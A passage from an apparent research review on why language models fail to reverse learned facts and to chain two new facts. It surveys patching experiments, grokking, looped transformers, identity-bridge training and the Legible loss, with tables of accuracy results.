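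To test the first cause, the researchers built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. This forces the predicted representation to match the one the model forms when it reads. The model learned to reverse facts, but it performed worse with more layers and when more people shared a first or last name. In deeper versions, performance fell almost to zero when 20 people shared each name.

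The next test replaced part of the network with a memory layer that stores each distinct name separately, which removes the overlap. This improved reversal considerably. Adding the same layer to an ordinary transformer did not help, so inconsistency appears to be the main obstacle and entanglement a further one. In *Identity Bridge*, accuracy fell as names took up more tokens, which also fits this account.

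On this view, reversed text and blank-filling address the reversal curse without fixing its cause, because they leave the model with two unconnected records of one fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues found what appear to be such separate records. Wang and Sun also show how a connected record would help. If a model learns that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it can add the values to get 8, but it needs a reversal to conclude that Z is 8. Their modified model solved problems that chained such steps through thousands of learned facts. It did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the facts in their prompts.

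They acknowledge that their solution depends on human help. The designer has to know where in the network a concept forms, and the memory layer assumes that every name refers to exactly one thing. That assumption would cause problems when one person has two names, as Tom Cruise's mother does.

One result fits their account poorly. Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a left-to-right model from scratch on 1,000 made-up entities with 20 relations. The training data included 39,800 of the 40,000 possible facts, counting each direction separately. The model still scored near zero on the 200 facts it had not seen, although it had learned their forward versions and had seen thousands of examples of how to reverse a fact. This experiment differs from theirs in several ways, including the number of entities and the random tokens placed around each fact. If the binding account is right, making this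 model use one vector per entity for both reading and predicting should raise its score well above zero.

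## Why the second hop fails: small trained models and changes inside large ones

In the experiment with invented couples, models learned both facts but could not combine them to get from Russ to Showing, and the experiment did not show why. Researchers have since looked for the cause in small transformers trained from scratch, where they know exactly which facts the model has seen in combination. They have also used patching in large models, replacing the internal state at one point with another to see what the answer depends on.

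### Grokking and late bridge entities

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained transformers on made-up facts and the answers to some of the two-hop questions those facts allow. The models first memorized these answers and could answer new two-hop questions only after very long training, a delayed improvement called grokking.

The jump never extended to questions built from facts that the model had seen only on their own. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the jump happened only when the training data had more than about 5.4 two-hop examples per individual fact, and that a standard set of real multi-hop questions has about 0.5.

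In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied pretrained models and suggested that the second lookup may fail because the model works out the bridge entity too late, when too few layers remain. When they copied the state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which they call back-patching, the models correctly answered some of the questions they had previously got wrong.

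Later work challenges the timing account. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) report in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that the answer can become readable from a model's internal state before the bridge entity does, and Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same. This is hard to reconcile with a model that finishes one lookup before starting the next.

### Four kinds of new question

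Zhang and colleagues built on the grokking experiment. They made up 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and represented each entity and each relation by a single token. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95% of the facts, each about seven times as a first hop and seven times as a second, so the model learned the other 5% without any practice in combining them.

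Suppose the model has learned that Ann's teacher is Bo and that Bo's hometown is Cork, and has practiced combining each fact with other facts but never with each other. It has also learned that Dee's teacher is Bo and that Bo's favorite dish is ramen, but has never practiced combining either fact with another. The names are invented, but the accuracies are from the experiment.

| New question | First hop | Second hop | Accuracy |
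|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Ann's teacher from? | Practiced | Practiced | 100% |
| Where is Dee's teacher from? | Unpracticed | Practiced | Above 80% |
| What is Ann's teacher's favorite dish? | Practiced | Unpracticed | Near 0% |
| What is Dee's teacher's favorite dish? | Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Near 0% |

The model succeeds if it has practiced the second hop. Otherwise it fails, even after 3.5 million training steps. It does not need separate practice on the first hop.

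The researcher in the forum thread suggested that a model could get from Russ to Showing only if other two-hop questions had used both the marriage and the birthplace. These results indicate that only the birthplace needs to have been used. They may also explain why Llama could use Nadia's favorite language as a first hop after learning it only as a single fact, which had puzzled the researcher.

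### Inside the eight layers

Zhang and colleagues decoded the internal state at each layer as if it came from the last one. By layer 5, decoding the state at the first relation ("teacher") already gave Bo. The final answer became likely only in later layers, so the model does the first lookup in its lower layers and the second in its top three.

They then patched the model at layer 5. While it answered the question about Ann's teacher, they replaced the state that stood for Bo with one from a different fact that also leads to Bo, such as the fact about Dee. If the model still answers Cork, it represents Bo in the same way whichever fact led to him. Early in training, the swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. The model began to answer correctly after swaps with practiced facts as its accuracy rose on the first kind of question in the table, and after swaps with unpracticed facts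 as its accuracy rose on the second kind. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model relied on that state.

The model can thus find Bo from either fact, so the failures must come from the second lookup. When it answers a single question about Bo's favorite dish, the lower layers retrieve ramen and the top layers pass it to the output. Blocking the top three layers from reading the token for Bo has only a minor effect on these answers. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Bo, so the top layers have to look up ramen. Blocking them from reading the position where the model has found Bo reduces two-hop accuracy to almost zero.

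Training on the single fact therefore stores ramen in the lower layers, where the second hop can't use it. Training that uses a fact as the second hop seems to store another copy in the top layers. This agrees with the earlier estimate that direct answers require learning each fact twice, and with Feng and colleagues' freezing experiment, in which OLMo-7b could barely use a new second-hop fact unless its late layers stored it.

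The same work by Feng and colleagues is a reason not to generalize from the small model's failure. OLMo-7b's training never used the invented mayors as second hops, yet the model ranked the right mayor near the top of 20 candidates. Ranking candidates is easier than producing an answer, but the small model's near-zero accuracy may still be lower than a model with ordinary pretraining would achieve.

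### Using the same layers twice

If the top layers lack facts that the lower layers have, one fix is to give both the same weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a looped model, which passes text through the same four layers twice.

This works only if the state that stands for Bo after the first pass resembles the state the model has when it reads Bo's name. The researchers compared the two with cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and almost exactly 0 in the ordinary one.

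The looped models did much better on the questions that had failed:

| Model and data | Only the second hop unpracticed | Both hops unpracticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, made-up facts | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, made-up facts | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata facts | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata facts | 74% | 62% |

The 84% figure is uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives about 60% for what seems to be the same test. Both figures are far above the ordinary model's. The researchers took the Wikidata facts from an unusually dense part of the database, which let them keep the ratio of 7.2 two-hop examples per practiced fact, so the results may not apply to ordinary text.

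A more direct repair also worked. The researchers trained the ordinary model's top layers further on the unpracticed facts, using internal states instead of tokens as input. Accuracy on both failing kinds of question rose substantially, although the model still had no two-hop practice with those facts. This is good evidence that the top layers had lacked the facts.

One researcher suspects that a looped design would help GPT-6 Astra. The looped result makes this more plausible, but results from an eight-layer model can't confirm how a commercial model works.

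### An identity bridge between the hops

Lin, Chen and Xu trained small transformers only on single facts. The models learned the facts but failed to combine them. The researchers then added examples in which the model has to repeat a bridge entity, such as "Hay" followed by "Hay". With this addition, called an identity bridge, the models began to answer two-hop questions. Later work applied the identity bridge to the reversal curse.

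Using patching, the researchers took the state in which a model was about to produce the bridge entity and inserted it where the model would normally read that entity's name. In the couples example, the state after "Russ's spouse" would replace "Hay" in the question about Hay's birthplace. Without the identity bridge, the model never found the answer. This showed the mismatch between producing and reading an entity that Balesni and colleagues also suspect.

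With the repair, accuracy was nearly 100% when each person had only one first-hop fact, but it fell steadily as the number rose to nine. When the researchers kept the identity examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy roughly matched the proportion kept, so the model had not learned a general rule that it could apply to entities without such examples.

Lin, Chen and Xu explain the success by the same tendency toward a small nuclear norm that explains the repair for reversal. In the example with Alice and Bob, the identity facts made the norm smallest when the model also filled in the reversed link. Here the matrix has the same form, but the link from Russ to Showing replaces the reversed one, so training favors that link. Without the identity bridge, leaving the link at 0 doesn't increase the norm, so training doesn't push the model to connect Russ with Showing.

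Their theorems cover many triplets in a one-layer model, under some technical assumptions. The right answer gets the highest score on every two-hop question with the identity bridge, and on none without it. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar pair of results for another simplified model. In that model, the identity bridge makes the representations of Russ and Hay alike, so what the model learns about Hay carries over to Russ.

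A one-layer model can't do one lookup after another, so it must be using a direct link from Russ to Showing. Lin, Chen and Xu call this a shortcut. It differs from the shortcuts that spoil tests on real facts, because no training text mentions Russ and Showing together. The model in effect combined the facts during training, not when asked the question. If Hay's birthplace changed later, such a model might well still answer Showing.

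They argue that large models do something similar. After fine-tuning pretrained models on real single facts, they asked in which city a novel "was born", leaving out the first relation, from the novel to its author. When a model had learned to answer the full two-hop question, the right city had also become a more likely answer to the shortened one. This is weak evidence for a direct link, because novels don't have birthplaces and the model may have supplied the missing author and then done both hops.

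Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights could also move small transformers closer to handling the two hops as separate steps. The model's internal state after the first hop came to resemble its state when reading the bridge entity, and accuracy on the harder datasets largely recovered.

### A word to say and an entity to read

Shi argues that the same mismatch causes the failure in large models. On this account, fine-tuning stores "Japan" as a word to output after a question about someone's citizenship, but the second hop requires the state the model is in when it processes text about Japan.

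To test this, Shi taught Qwen2.5-7B that Lena Hart is now Japanese, then looked at the model's internal state at the end of phrases such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". At layer 24 of 28, ordinary fine-tuning had not brought this state closer to the original model's state for reading "Japan". The typical distance, on a relative scale, was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 afterward. In most cases, the state still resembled the one for her old country more than the one for her new country.

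Shi then patched the phrase with the original model's state from reading the new entity. Accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55% across the standard methods of teaching the fact. Patching in the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This shows that the second hop still works when Japan is represented in a suitable form, but not that the model would have found Japan without the patch, which supplies the answer to the first hop.

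Legible aims for that form directly by adding two terms to the usual loss:

total loss = loss on the text + w × (‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖² + keep)

Here h is the state, in the model being trained, at the end of the phrase about Lena Hart's country, and e is the original model's state at "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The first term is small when h and e match. The second, "keep", penalizes changes in how the model processes the same phrase about three other people, and w sets how much both terms count.

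The best evidence for Shi's distinction is a comparison of targets, because it changes only what h should match. When Shi replaced Legible's target with the vector that makes a model say the entity's name, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from 62–71% to 22–23%. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 25–27%, with the vector that represents the name as input. All three targets identify Japan, so a model needs more than the bridge entity's identity at the right place.

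Shi also used the mixed benchmark from Balesni and colleagues, with 18 sets of invented people linked to real things. The model learned all 20 facts in a set together, and the test had 1,380 two-hop questions:

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8% | 9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Best result with either penalty from the couples experiment | 22% | 20% |
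| Legible | 49% | 41% |
| Second hop alone, with the real thing named | 67% | 66% |

The last row is roughly the upper limit, since a model can't complete a chain if it hasn't learned the second fact. For Llama, Legible recovers about three-quarters of that limit.

The first row shows how often a model could guess the answer before it had learned anything about these people, which the original results did not include. Nearly half of Llama's 17% may come from such guesses, and fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by only two percentage points. One natural fact therefore helps less reliably than the original average of about 20% suggests.

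Shi's experiment also tests the penalties more fairly than the couples experiment, where the model could satisfy them by memorization. Shi applied them to every new fact that the test used, and they still helped little. This suggests that the problem is more that the penalties target the wrong thing than that the model generalizes poorly.

These results come from a preprint whose single author, Shi, also ran all the rival methods. In every clear test of combining facts, the model had learned about the bridge entity before fine-tuning. Shi did not test two invented facts joined by an invented person such as Hay. With Legible, the model correctly answers 85–89% of the cases that change both hops, but the final answer in those cases is a name it has just been trained to produce, and ordinary fine-tuning also does well on such answers.

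### Two new facts about real entities

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, ran a test similar to the imagined one about Scala's mascot, in which the bridge entity is real and both facts are new. They used real but obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases, and the models knew about 4–6% of them beforehand. One pair of facts is that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets it. The two-hop question is which drug targets a protein found in embryos.

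They fine-tuned six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 facts at a time. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5–18% of the two-hop questions. So a real bridge entity is not enough when both facts are new. But IGFBP3 is much less familiar than Scala, so a well-known bridge might still help somewhat.

Accuracy was higher, at 30–61%, when a model learned only the facts behind a single question. But such a model has just been trained to output "mecasermin" as one of very few answers, so it may repeat it whatever the question. This is the single-name problem from Mayne's experiment, and it makes the runs with 1,000 facts better evidence.

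Dai and colleagues copied the model's own state at the first entity, such as "embryo", from one layer to another within the same two-hop question. This form of patching adds no outside information, yet with the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 18–54%. They conclude that the model already has the necessary information, but in layers where the second hop doesn't use it.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 11% to 54%, but its 36 layers give 1,296 pairs, each a chance to get the answer by luck. Copying in a state from an unrelated question raised accuracy to only 18%, but that control had one attempt per layer instead of one per pair.

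Dai and colleagues found that early states also helped when moved forward into the middle layers, whereas back-patching would suggest that only late states help when moved earlier. They take this as evidence that the useful information isn't simply arriving too late. Shi's patches support a weaker version of the timing account, since supplying the bridge entity helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones.

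Some of the failures in this experiment may not be due to the two-hop curse. Three Qwen models reached only 13–39% accuracy when asked to write out their steps. Either they could not use the new facts even in writing, or fine-tuning on short answers had made them bad at following the required format, since any reply without the label "Answer:" counted as wrong.

### Missing reasoning or unsuitable storage

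These studies bear on a dispute about what the models lack. One side holds that a model hasn't learned to reason with new facts and needs training on questions that use them. The other holds that it can reason but has stored the facts in a form or place that its reasoning can't use.

Shi tested the first view with CaKE, a method that adds practice questions written by another language model. On the 213 two-hop questions, models trained with CaKE scored 27–34%, against 30% for ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrases. Models that practiced on questions they had written themselves scored only 34–38%. A lack of reasoning examples does not seem to be the main problem for facts with a familiar bridge entity.

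Zhang and colleagues explain their result by saying that the top layers learn to map a finished answer to the output, not to reason from an entity. But their model answered every question of the first kind correctly, so it had learned how to combine facts. It failed on particular facts it had learned only one at a time. "Unsuitable storage" describes this at least as well, and practice helps because it stores the fact again where the second hop needs it.

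AlphaEdit is an existing method that changes a fact by editing the weights of a model's early layers. In Shi's tests, it scored 46–53% when the changed fact was the first hop and the second was a natural fact, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. When the changed fact was the second hop, AlphaEdit scored 2–12%. These results match those from freezing OLMo-7b.

So the evidence favors the storage explanation, but the accounts place the fault at different points. According to Shi, and to Lin, Chen and Xu, the first hop produces the bridge entity in the wrong form. According to Zhang and colleagues, the first hop works, but the second fact is stored in the wrong layers. These claims don't conflict, because each experiment's setup meant the other fault could hardly appear. Shi used natural second facts that the models had mostly learned, and Zhang's model had been trained to use bridge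 entities on hundreds of thousands of questions.

Dai and colleagues' account is harder to reconcile with Shi's. Their training method pulls the first entity's middle-layer state toward its state in a later layer. In their tests, it raised accuracy from about 9% to 17% and from 10% to 19% on two Qwen models, with smaller gains on two Llama models. In Shi's tests, the same method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning and damaged many other facts. But Shi taught one change at a time, while Dai and colleagues taught 1,000 facts together, so the results don't show which description of the stored state is right.

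### What a natural fact changes

The couples experiment probably has both faults. Fine-tuning teaches the model to say Hay after a question about Russ's spouse, and it stores Hay's birthplace where the model can retrieve it only when a question names Hay. A natural second fact would remove the second fault if pretraining had also stored that fact in the late layers. The first fault would remain, which fits the modest scores after ordinary fine-tuning and the large improvement from Legible.

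This also fits the results for the reverse order. When the first hop is natural and the second is invented, the model can find the bridge entity but may have stored the new fact in too early a layer. Feng and colleagues' models did worse in this case. When both facts are new and the bridge entity is real, both problems can occur, as the low scores from Dai and colleagues suggest.

Nobody has yet shown that pretraining stores natural facts in both places, so this explanation is incomplete. The first fault also affects natural facts. Shi used Legible to retrain Qwen on facts it had already learned, so the training added no new information. Accuracy on chains that combined these facts with an untrained second relation rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

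A patching experiment on the invented couples could separate the two faults. After fine-tuning, an experimenter would take the model's internal state from reading "Hay" and insert it at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse", one layer at a time. If the model then output Hay's birthplace, Showing, even when the state was inserted in the middle layers, the main fault would be the form in which the first hop represents Hay. If this worked only in the earliest layers, the birthplace would be stored in layers too early for a second lookup, as in Zhang and colleagues' small model.
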